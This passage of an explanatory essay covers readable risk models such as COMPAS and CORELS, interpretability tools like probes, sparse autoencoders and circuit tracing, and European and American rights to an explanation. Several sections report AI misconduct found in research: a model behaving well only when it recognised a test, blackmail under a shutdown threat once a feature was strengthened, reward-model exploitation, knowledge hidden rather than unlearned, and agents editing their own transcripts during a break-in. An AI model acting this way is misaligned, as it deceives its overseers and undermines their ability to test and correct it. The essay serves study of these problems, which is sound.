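Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. In 2013 a judge mentioned these ratings, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation and imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

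Loomis appealed, arguing that Northpointe's secrecy prevented him from checking whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court pointed out that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could have corrected the answers it listed, such as his 12 earlier arrests. It also accepted the judge's statement that he would have given the same sentence without the score.

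But the court barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any report that includes a score to carry written warnings, among them that the formula is secret, that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody has tested it on Wisconsin's population.

After the ruling, Loomis could confirm that the police had arrested him 12 times, but he could not find out how much this had raised his score, or whether a mistake in another input was worth contesting. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". Lawyers for both sides had few answers when the judges asked how it worked, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe.

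A COMPAS score can change a defendant's sentence. ProPublica describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution had recommended a year in county jail as part of a plea deal, but after seeing Zilly's scores, the judge overturned the deal and gave him two years in state prison. The judge later reduced this to 18 months, which he said was probably what he would have given without the scores.

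### A rule list that does as well

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used ProPublica's Florida data to see whether a model that anyone could read would do as well. Rudin was one of the team. Their program, CORELS, produced this list, which a reader follows from the top until a line applies:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18–20, predict an arrest within two years.
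2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Bernard Parker was 21 when police found marijuana in his car, and he had one earlier arrest. COMPAS gave him a 10, the worst possible score. He was too old for the first line of the list and had too few prior offences for the second, and the third did not apply, so the list predicts no arrest. Parker had none in the period that ProPublica checked. Angwin, Larson and colleagues chose him and nine others for *What Algorithmic Injustice Looks Like in Real Life* to show COMPAS going wrong, so his case is little evidence of which method is better.

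James Rivelli, another of the ten, shows more clearly how a readable rule helps. Rivelli, 53, had three earlier charges on his listed record, and said he had also been to prison in Massachusetts for drug trafficking. If each counts as one prior offence, the list predicts no arrest without the Massachusetts case and an arrest with it, so anyone can see that the missing record matters. COMPAS rated him a 3, and nobody outside Northpointe could say whether a fuller record would have changed that. Loomis, with 12 prior offences, would fall under the third line at the latest. The list would not have given him a better prediction, but he would have known what to dispute.

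The list was right 66.5% of the time on defendants it had not learned from, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. With around 7,000 defendants, a gap of half a point could easily be luck. Neither figure is impressive, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone in ProPublica's data would have been right 55% of the time. The comparison shows that COMPAS gained no measurable accuracy from its extra questions, but it does not show that either method is good enough to decide who goes to jail.

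A longer form is also more likely to contain a mistake. Rudin points out that if the people who fill in the form get 1% of its 130 or more factors wrong, most forms will contain an error. For exactly 130 factors, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with about 3% for the three facts in the rule list.

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest penalty, which is the share of defendants the list gets wrong plus λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the predictions, or 70 out of 7,000, to be worth including. There are far too many lists to try one by one, so the program skips any list whose opening rules already make so many mistakes that no ending could beat the best list found so far. On the Florida data, it took less than a minute to find the best list and prove that no other combination of the same candidate rules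 had a lower penalty. The proof applies only to the training data, so the list still needs testing on new people.

### Why simple models often do as well

Many models can fit the same data about equally well. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. There are 142,506 ways to choose five factors from 30 for a formula, and many of the resulting formulas may be almost as accurate as the best one. Rudin argues that when there are many good models, at least one is probably simple.

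A readable model is most likely to predict as well as an opaque one when the outcome depends heavily on things the data leave out. For example, whether someone is arrested again depends partly on job offers, friends and where the police patrol. A more complicated model may therefore predict new arrests little better than a simple one that uses age and criminal record.

Breiman thought that accuracy and interpretability were usually in conflict. His main example compared a single decision tree, which is easy to read, with a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees and is usually more accurate but much harder to follow. He also thought the Rashomon effect made simple models less informative than they look. If three short formulas fit equally well but use different factors, someone who reads only one may get the wrong idea of what causes the outcome.

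Rudin replies that such comparisons often use old methods, which build a tree one question at a time and never go back to improve an earlier choice. She also thinks that tests on a fixed set of data don't measure the main benefit of a readable model, which is that people can see what is wrong with the data and correct it. When she worked to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, but cleaning up the data improved the predictions significantly. Similarly, the pneumonia researchers found the asthma problem in a readable rule.

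Breiman's warning about causes still applies, and Angelino and colleagues say that their rules only predict. The Rashomon effect also means that one model can rate someone like Parker as dangerous while an equally accurate one does not, so the choice of model can decide what happens to that person. Rudin offers her argument as a reason to expect good simple models, not a guarantee, so somebody has to try to build one in each new field.

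### Comparisons with current models

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants were supposed to predict loan defaults with a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and won a prize. She reports that the readable models performed as well as the opaque ones.

More recent results vary more. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven tables of data by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common outcomes equal weight. The better of logistic regression and a single decision tree came within about 0.04 of the best opaque model on five tables, but fell short by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. The paper's own model, a neural network that its developers class as fully interpretable, stayed within 0.02 of the best opaque model on six tables and within 0.07 on the last. However, a network's learned features are harder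 to follow than four lines of rules.

An additive model, which fits a separate curve to each factor and adds the results, is often a good compromise between readability and accuracy. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. But boosted trees, the hard-to-read method that Epic used for its second sepsis model, usually perform best on tables. A readable model that matches a neural network may therefore still be less accurate than the best opaque model.

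*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measured the accuracy lost by using a readable model. Its black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model. The paper concludes, contrary to Rudin, that people can keep this extra accuracy and explain the black box afterwards, since predictions rebuilt from the explanations came close to the black box's own. This shows that the explanations were good on average, but that may not help an applicant whose explanation is wrong. While writing their code, the researchers also discovered that reading LIME's output in the obvious way reversed every explanation. They caught the mistake, but it supports Rudin's complaint that anyone who explains a black box has to check two programs.

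Readable models also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 kinds on 216 tabular datasets and found that the methods designed to produce the shortest models took significantly longer to train. The researchers could tell from the data which kind was likely to do best when the task was to predict a number. This was harder to tell when the task was to sort people into classes, as courts and banks do, so a developer may have to try several kinds.

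The comparison in *XNNTab* leaves out tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables and can then make predictions about a new one. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tries to make these models readable by tying each prediction to similar past cases. Doctors and lawyers already reason this way, and they could judge whether the similarities were relevant.

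### Images, language and unfair rules

All these comparisons use tables whose columns mean something, such as age or income. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a short rule about pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images, and proposes networks that people can partly read. One she helped develop identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it is based on. But the network also learns what counts as similar, and a person who sees that it matched two heads still does not know whether it matched them by shape, colour or background.

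Large language models have no comparable readable substitute. Nobody has written a list of rules that can translate a contract or debug a program as well as Claude or GPT can. Rudin's argument therefore does little to address Amodei's worries, which are about these systems.

A readable model can also be unfair. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a points system for predicting who would break parole, and it counted being a "recent immigrant" against people. The CORELS list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record, and its errors differ by race about as much as those of COMPAS. Both were trained or tested on arrest data, which reflects where police look for crime as well as who commits it. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents another readable method, warns that its rules may pick up bias from the data.

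A readable model at least lets people see what they are objecting to. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) describes how the law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin reconstructed COMPAS's score for violent crime and found that age accounted for roughly 60% of it. A judge who considers youth a reason for leniency might not realise that a score was high mostly because the defendant was young. With the rule list, the judge could see the role of age by reading the first line.

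### Whether the law should require readable models

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. In *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, Guillaud (2026) approvingly quotes a similar recent proposal by the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril. Kayser-Bril thinks the market will not solve the problem, because nobody will pay for a model made up of a few conditions they can apply in their heads. By comparison, Broward County was paying about $22,000 a year for COMPAS, a proprietary model.

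Someone would still have to pay for finding those conditions. Rudin proposes giving developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, and expects universities and charities to be interested. This is realistic for the courts. According to ProPublica, a charitable foundation developed the Public Safety Assessment, another risk score, and states including Kentucky and Arizona were using it in 2016.

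The law would need to define "interpretable" carefully. COMPAS may already be simple enough to read, so a rule about a model's form would not help defendants unless it also required Northpointe to publish the formula. Rudin avoids this problem by counting secret models as black boxes. She also says that interpretability means different things in different fields, which is true but would give companies room to dispute the definition in court.

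The phrase "equally well" is just as difficult. An opaque model will often score a fraction of a point higher than a readable one, so a law that required an exact tie would rarely apply. If the law allowed a margin, the readable model's extra mistakes would harm someone. A test on old records can also favour the wrong model, as it would have in the pneumonia case.

A company that sells a black-box model also has no reason to look hard for a readable one that could replace it. Rudin complains that researchers tune their own methods carefully and competing ones poorly, and the company could do the same to protect its sales. Outsiders would need data like ProPublica's to show that a readable model works as well.

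Despite these problems, the ban makes sense for public bodies that judge individuals on a short list of facts, as in decisions about bail or benefits. The people affected have a strong claim to know the rule, and letting them contest it is worth a small loss of accuracy. For private lenders, Rudin's weaker proposal is a better start. It would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A bank could still choose the opaque model, but it would have to show how much accuracy it gained, and if its readable model did suspiciously badly, others would have a reason to build a better one. Neither proposal would do much about chatbots, because there is no readable model to compare them with.

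## What research into models' inner workings can and cannot yet show

Nobody can replace a large language model with a short list of rules, so understanding one requires studying the opaque model itself. Mechanistic interpretability offers several tools for this, which are most valuable when they reveal faults that ordinary tests of a model's outputs would miss.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. To detect when a language model is dealing with a harmful request, for example, they might label a few thousand requests as harmful or harmless, run each one through the model and record the activity at one layer as a list *x* of several thousand numbers. The probe then computes *p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), which means it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that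 the request is harmful. Training changes only the probe, not the language model.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on probes for Gemma 2, a small open model. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples, then tested them on harmful requests that used unfamiliar tricks to get past the model's safeguards, and on harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding question in capital letters. The probes separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones almost perfectly.

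A probe takes little extra computation to run, because it reads activity that the model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has used probes to catch misuse of its Gemini models, but that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Like any other learned model, a probe can become unreliable when its inputs differ from those it was trained on.

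In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested whether a probe could detect deception by Meta's Llama 3.3. It caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers tested, at a setting that raised a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations. Suppose a model gives a million answers and 100 of them are deceptive. At those rates, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. The researchers did not think the probe performed well enough to be a robust defence.

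Someone has to think of a fault before they can train a probe to find it. A probe may also pick up information that the network never uses. For example, a bank could train one to tell from its loan network's activity whether an applicant has recently moved. If the probe succeeded, that would prove only that the activity contains this information, as expected if the application form asks for it. To learn whether the information affects the decision, the bank would have to change the part of the activity that represents it and see whether the applicant's score changed.

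### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can reveal things that nobody thought to label. For each activity *x*, it calculates a strength *f*, which is zero or more, for every feature on a long list. Each feature has a direction *d*, a list of numbers as long as *x*. The autoencoder rebuilds the activity as *x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, and training tries to make this total as small as possible:

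‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The squared difference between *x* and *x̂* is the reconstruction error, which is large when the features leave out much of the activity. The sum of the strengths, multiplied by λ, is the sparsity penalty, which favours descriptions that use few features. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could describe every word with thousands of weak features, too many for anyone to interpret. If λ is too large, the autoencoder uses almost no features and its description leaves out most of the activity.

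The earlier example of a network with two neurons shows how the penalty helps. That network stores a car as (1, 0), a cat as (−0.5, 0.87) and a bridge as (−0.5, −0.87). When a car and a cat appear together, its activity is (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of 1 for car, 1 for cat and 0 for bridge rebuild this exactly, but so do strengths of 2, 2 and 1. The first set adds up to 2 and the second to 5, so the penalty favours the first, which is the correct description.

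But the penalty can also favour a wrong one. If the autoencoder has room for a fourth feature, that feature's direction could be (0.5, 0.87), and it could then rebuild the activity by itself with a strength of 1. Training might therefore produce a "car with cat" feature, even though the network only tracks cars and cats separately.

Real autoencoders make substantial errors. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of online notes, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activity at one layer, the language model predicts text no better than one trained with a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71%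 of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also compared autoencoders with probes at spotting harmful requests. A detector that used a single readable feature from the autoencoder could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected a detector built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar tricks, because it would be less likely to depend on accidents of the training data.

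The autoencoders did help the team find a practical fault in its data. The harmful and harmless examples came from different collections, and the features revealed differences in formatting, such as whether a request ended in brackets. A probe could have learned to detect brackets instead of harmful intent, the same kind of mistake as that of the X-ray networks that recognised hospitals. The team corrected the fault before training the final probes.

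Even this success may not have required an autoencoder, since Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that simpler methods could detect such accidental patterns about as well. The researchers had wanted autoencoders to outperform simpler methods, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had built a strong simple method for comparison.

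### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not explain. Researchers train a network similar to a sparse autoencoder to imitate what the model's layers of neurons compute, using features that people can interpret. They run one prompt through this imitation and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They then remove the weak connections, which leaves a diagram small enough to study. Because the diagram describes the imitation, they also change the corresponding activity in the real model and check whether its answer changes as the diagram predicts.

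Anthropic used this method in its 2025 study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does sums. The study also traced how the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" the likely next word. Another path led directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had been using Texas as an intermediate step.

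The study also used the method to explain why language models sometimes invent answers. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a well-known paper that he did not write. A group of features that lead the model to decline questions seemed to be active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model did not have the right answer. People already knew that language models invent things, but the tracing gave developers an idea of where to intervene.

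Anthropic's researchers wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One difficulty is that features with similar labels can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features active on the word "green". When the researchers suppressed one of them, the model said that grass was red. Suppressing the other didn't affect the model's answer about grass, but it changed the answer when they asked for the code that web pages use for green.

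The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar features and asked it to rank those in each group by how likely they were to change an answer. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when it saw only the passages that most activated each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw which words and later features each one promoted. Anyone who relies on a feature's label to explain what a model did therefore risks choosing the wrong feature.

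In one safety study, researchers strengthened several features related to desperation, one at a time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 faced a fictional threat of being shut down. The model normally recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. Only one of the features, when strengthened, led it to blackmail the person responsible. This shows that the feature can cause such behaviour, but not that it would ever become so active without intervention.

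### Looking for a planted flaw

Researchers can test their tools by deliberately giving a model a flaw and asking other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). During training, a separate program often scores a language model's answers. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting supposed errors in such a program, for example by adding chocolate to recipes because the program was said to favour it. They then asked four teams who did not know about this training to investigate the model.

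Three teams could study the model's internal activity and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. This is good evidence that auditors need more than conversation with the model, but weaker evidence that interpretability helps, because the successful teams also had the training data. Searching those data by meaning, without looking inside the model, also worked well.

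*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that uses two copies of a language model. One learns to describe the original model's internal activity in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from that description. The pair is trained to make the reconstruction match the original, so the description has to carry information about the activity. In an automated version of the auditing exercise, AI agents with this tool did better than agents with the other methods tested, and could succeed without the training data.

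The descriptions are easy to read and therefore easy to believe, but the training doesn't require them to be true. The two copies might settle on wording that carries the right information but means something else to a person. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given description, and that the describing model may invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with independent methods, and anyone who uses the tool will need to do the same.

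Shone and Dunlap found in November 2026 that individual neurons can also help auditors. The neurons they chose detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because the neurons require no labels, an auditor can use them to look for a problem before anyone has collected examples of it. Changing the neurons' activity also altered a model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods did.

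Shone and Dunlap's most useful finding concerns "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous information. Developers usually check the result by questioning the model. If it has forgotten about hacking, for example, it should fail a test on hacking. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained this way and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Studying the models' neurons helped to show how. A developer who looked only at test scores might release such a model believing it was safe, and someone else might later recover the knowledge. This supports premise 3 more directly than most of the evidence about language models, because the models' answers were misleading and their internal activity helped to correct the mistake.

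Success with planted flaws may still overstate how well auditors can find accidental ones. Researchers plant a flaw by training the model specifically to have it, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that arises by accident. The auditors also know, or can guess, that there is something to find.

### Checks before release

Developers have begun to use these tools on models before release, and they describe some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of harmful behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one.

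Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it while the tests ran. The rate of bad behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. This technique, known as steering, may also disturb other things in the model, and it removed only part of the recognition. The 8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use. But the result showed that the 0% was misleading, which the company could not have learned from the original test scores.

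In April 2025, Amodei worried about models that behave well only when someone is testing them. Sonnet 4.5 was a real example within months. Later, during checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests without saying so in its written reasoning.

testingthewaters suggests judging any explanation of a model by whether it helps predict the model's behaviour better than the prompt alone does. A description of the model recognising a test may not meet this standard, because safety tests are often contrived and a program that saw only the prompt might also guess that it was a test. If subtracting the model's internal representation of being tested changes its behaviour, that is stronger evidence than a description alone.

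Developers will probably need tools for studying models' inner workings more as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic has seen a similar trend in its own models.

Investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had to work without these methods. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what OpenAI's agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to edit their own transcripts, and METR found small successful edits in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Henry found no mention of interpretability in METR's 91-page report.

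Monitoring the agents' written reasoning might have been an easier way to stop them than reading their internal activity. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company was not running that system on those agents at the time.

### Two changes of direction

In response to its disappointing results, Google DeepMind's team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, and in December it announced a move to "pragmatic interpretability". Its researchers now start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, such as reducing a model's ability to recognise tests, and use the simplest method that works. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the team, pointed out that simple steering had worked better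 on Claude Sonnet than more complex methods.

The team regretted how it had measured progress. For much of 2024, it had tried to build autoencoders with less reconstruction error for a given number of active features. But nobody knew how small the error had to be before an autoencoder was useful, so the team could not tell from a better score whether it understood the model any better. It still considered autoencoders useful for exploring unexpected behaviour. It also did not rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with more time and investment, though near-complete explanations felt "far out of reach".

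Some researchers fear that the new approach will prevent important discoveries. One commenter on the announcement asked readers to imagine Darwin or Newton having to predict the uses of their theories before devising them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if a method has to beat simpler methods at a practical task, researchers will keep whatever wins and drop work that might have led to understanding. These concerns are reasonable, but the history of autoencoders shows that without a practical test, a field can spend years improving a metric that may not matter.

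Anthropic also changed direction a year later. In April 2025, Amodei had aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team was moving from seeking full understanding to near-term safety work. The team now gives more attention to catching bad behaviour that does not appear in a model's reasoning, and to finding out what caused it.

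Anthropic can still pursue Amodei's aim of detecting problems without fully understanding a network, just as a doctor can detect many diseases without understanding everything about the body. The team's new work on monitoring and investigation is in some ways closer to that aim than a full account of a network would be. The change also does not rule out full understanding, and Cammarata is more hopeful about that than he used to be.

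The change shows that the team does not expect full understanding to arrive soon enough to help with the problems it faces now. Google DeepMind's researchers had reached a similar conclusion for partly different reasons. The two decisions support premise 1 because the people who made them have better access to advanced models than almost anyone else and have good reason to want full understanding to come soon.

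It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic meets its target of finding "most model problems", because nobody knows how many problems a model has. A team that finds 40 may have found most of them or very few. Researchers can estimate the share by planting a known number of flaws and counting how many the team finds, but this works only if natural flaws are about as easy to find as planted ones.

### The case against the research

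In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability has produced little of practical value after more than a decade of effort. They think its basic assumption is wrong because large networks, like the weather or a brain, are complex systems that people may never be able to compress into an explanation short enough to grasp. Just as meteorologists forecast storms without following individual molecules, Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across a whole network that correspond to things people care about, such as honesty, and learn to control them.

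Hendrycks helped develop the approach he prefers, so he is not neutral, but recent results partly support his view. Probes and steering both work with broad patterns of activity, without requiring researchers to break the network down into its parts. They have also produced several of the clearest practical successes, including the one with Sonnet 4.5. Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" when Google DeepMind announced its change of direction.

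The comparison with the weather is less convincing, because researchers can intervene in a network far more precisely than anyone can in a storm. They can suppress one feature, leave everything else unchanged and run the same prompt again. This precision made the swap from Texas to California possible. Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote before researchers used neurons to study unlearning. In that work, details of a network's mechanism revealed a practical fault.

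Another criticism, which Méloux and colleagues share, is that the tools can seem to find meaning where there is none. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated test rated the features the autoencoders found about as interpretable as those from trained models.

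An autoencoder can find a "cat" feature even in a random network, because the network still receives real text and its activity after the word "cat" differs from its activity after "car". The feature reflects the text and not anything the network has learned, but someone who sees only the feature and its label could mistake it for something learned. Researchers can guard against this mistake by running the same analysis on a random network as a control, and by checking that changing a feature affects the model's behaviour in the expected way. A random network would fail the second check, since changing a "Texas" feature will not make it name the capital of California.

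In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda writes that he does not expect any current line of research, including his own, to provide highly reliable safeguards against an AI far more capable than people. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes his view that interpretability may well show that a model has harmful aims, "but failure to do so tells us little". In an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said networks were too messy for researchers to offer the robust guarantees some people want.

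Nanda still thinks the research is worthwhile, even if it only improves the safety of the systems that come before such an AI. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarised the hope as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. That is optimistic for current tools. Even if they achieved that rate for every kind of concept, researchers would miss any given concept about 19% of the time.

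### Why ruling out a fault is harder than finding one

Auditors need only one convincing example to show that a model has a fault, and they can check that example by changing the relevant activity inside the model and seeing whether the behaviour changes. To show that a model has no serious fault, they would have to know what every part of it could do on every input it might receive.

Auditors may learn little from a search that finds nothing. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, which would appear as a single feature. They search a list that covers 3% of the model's features, roughly the share that Amodei's figures implied for Claude 3 Sonnet, and find nothing. If the feature was as likely to be on the list as any other, the chance that the model has the aim falls from 10% to 0.097 ÷ 0.997, or about 9.7%. If the list had covered 90% of the features,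 the chance would have fallen to about 1.1%.

This assumes that the auditors would recognise the feature. They might not, because two "green" features are hard to tell apart. A harmful aim may also be spread over many features that each look harmless, or appear only in circumstances that the auditors did not test. Auditors also don't know whether their list covers 3% or 90% of the model's features.

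Partial insight is most useful when it catches faults that other checks miss. Suppose that tests of a model's behaviour would catch 80% of dangerous models and a study of its internal activity would catch 50%. If the two methods fail independently, together they miss 10%, half as many as the tests alone. But if the internal study also misses every dangerous model that passes the tests, it adds nothing. The internal study of Sonnet 4.5 helped because the model's recognition of tests had made their results misleading, and researchers could detect that recognition inside the model.

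## What rules on explanation, human oversight and release can achieve

Researchers cannot yet show that a large model is free of serious faults, but organisations are already using opaque models. Some laws require these organisations to explain their decisions to the people affected, or to assign a person to supervise the system. Other laws and proposals cover what developers must disclose, what governments should buy and whether to delay a system's release. All of these measures depend on someone understanding the system to some degree, but they differ in who has to understand it and how much.

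### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone if it affects them significantly. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that people have explicitly agreed to. In those two cases, they can still give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

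It was unclear whether these rights covered credit-scoring companies, which advise lenders but do not lend. A German woman who had been refused a loan asked one of them, SCHUFA, for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said its clients made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not have those details.

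The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. A company whose clients often depart from its scores could still argue that the ruling does not apply to it.

A later case settled what the explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the formula and the value it assigned to each fact about her. He also thought she should see other people's scores from the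 six months before and after her own, so that she could check whether Dun & Bradstreet had treated her like everyone else.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be short and clear, so a company cannot just send a complex formula or describe every step. It also cannot use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

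The word "actually" rules out a plausible explanation that is unrelated to the decision. But a company that uses a neural network may not know what principles the network applies. The CJEU suggested that the company could instead tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The company can find that out by running the network again with different values, without understanding why the result changes. This makes the right practical but gives companies little reason to avoid opaque models. A stricter court might decide that a list of such changes does not describe any principles, which would make it hard for lenders that use neural networks to comply.

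Enforcing the right to an explanation is slow, and few people would spend years in court over a phone contract. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told the woman enough, and more than five years later judges were still working out what it had to tell her.

The GDPR may also change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that the European Commission's proposed amendments could make automated decisions the default in areas such as credit and employment, and make it easier for companies to refuse requests for data. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise between the member states dropped the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, and talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed on its own. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl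 (2026) expects Parliament to do so in February. The existing rights apply until a new law passes.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions people make with an AI system's help. Someone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to credit scoring, among other uses the Act classes as high-risk. A bank might comply by truthfully telling an applicant that an officer refused her after considering a risk score and her ability to repay. She would still not know what had raised her score.

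### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender must give the main reasons it actually relied on, even if she cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan. It cannot just say that she did not reach a qualifying score.

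The reasons a lender gives for denying credit can be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had not lived at her address long enough. It also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

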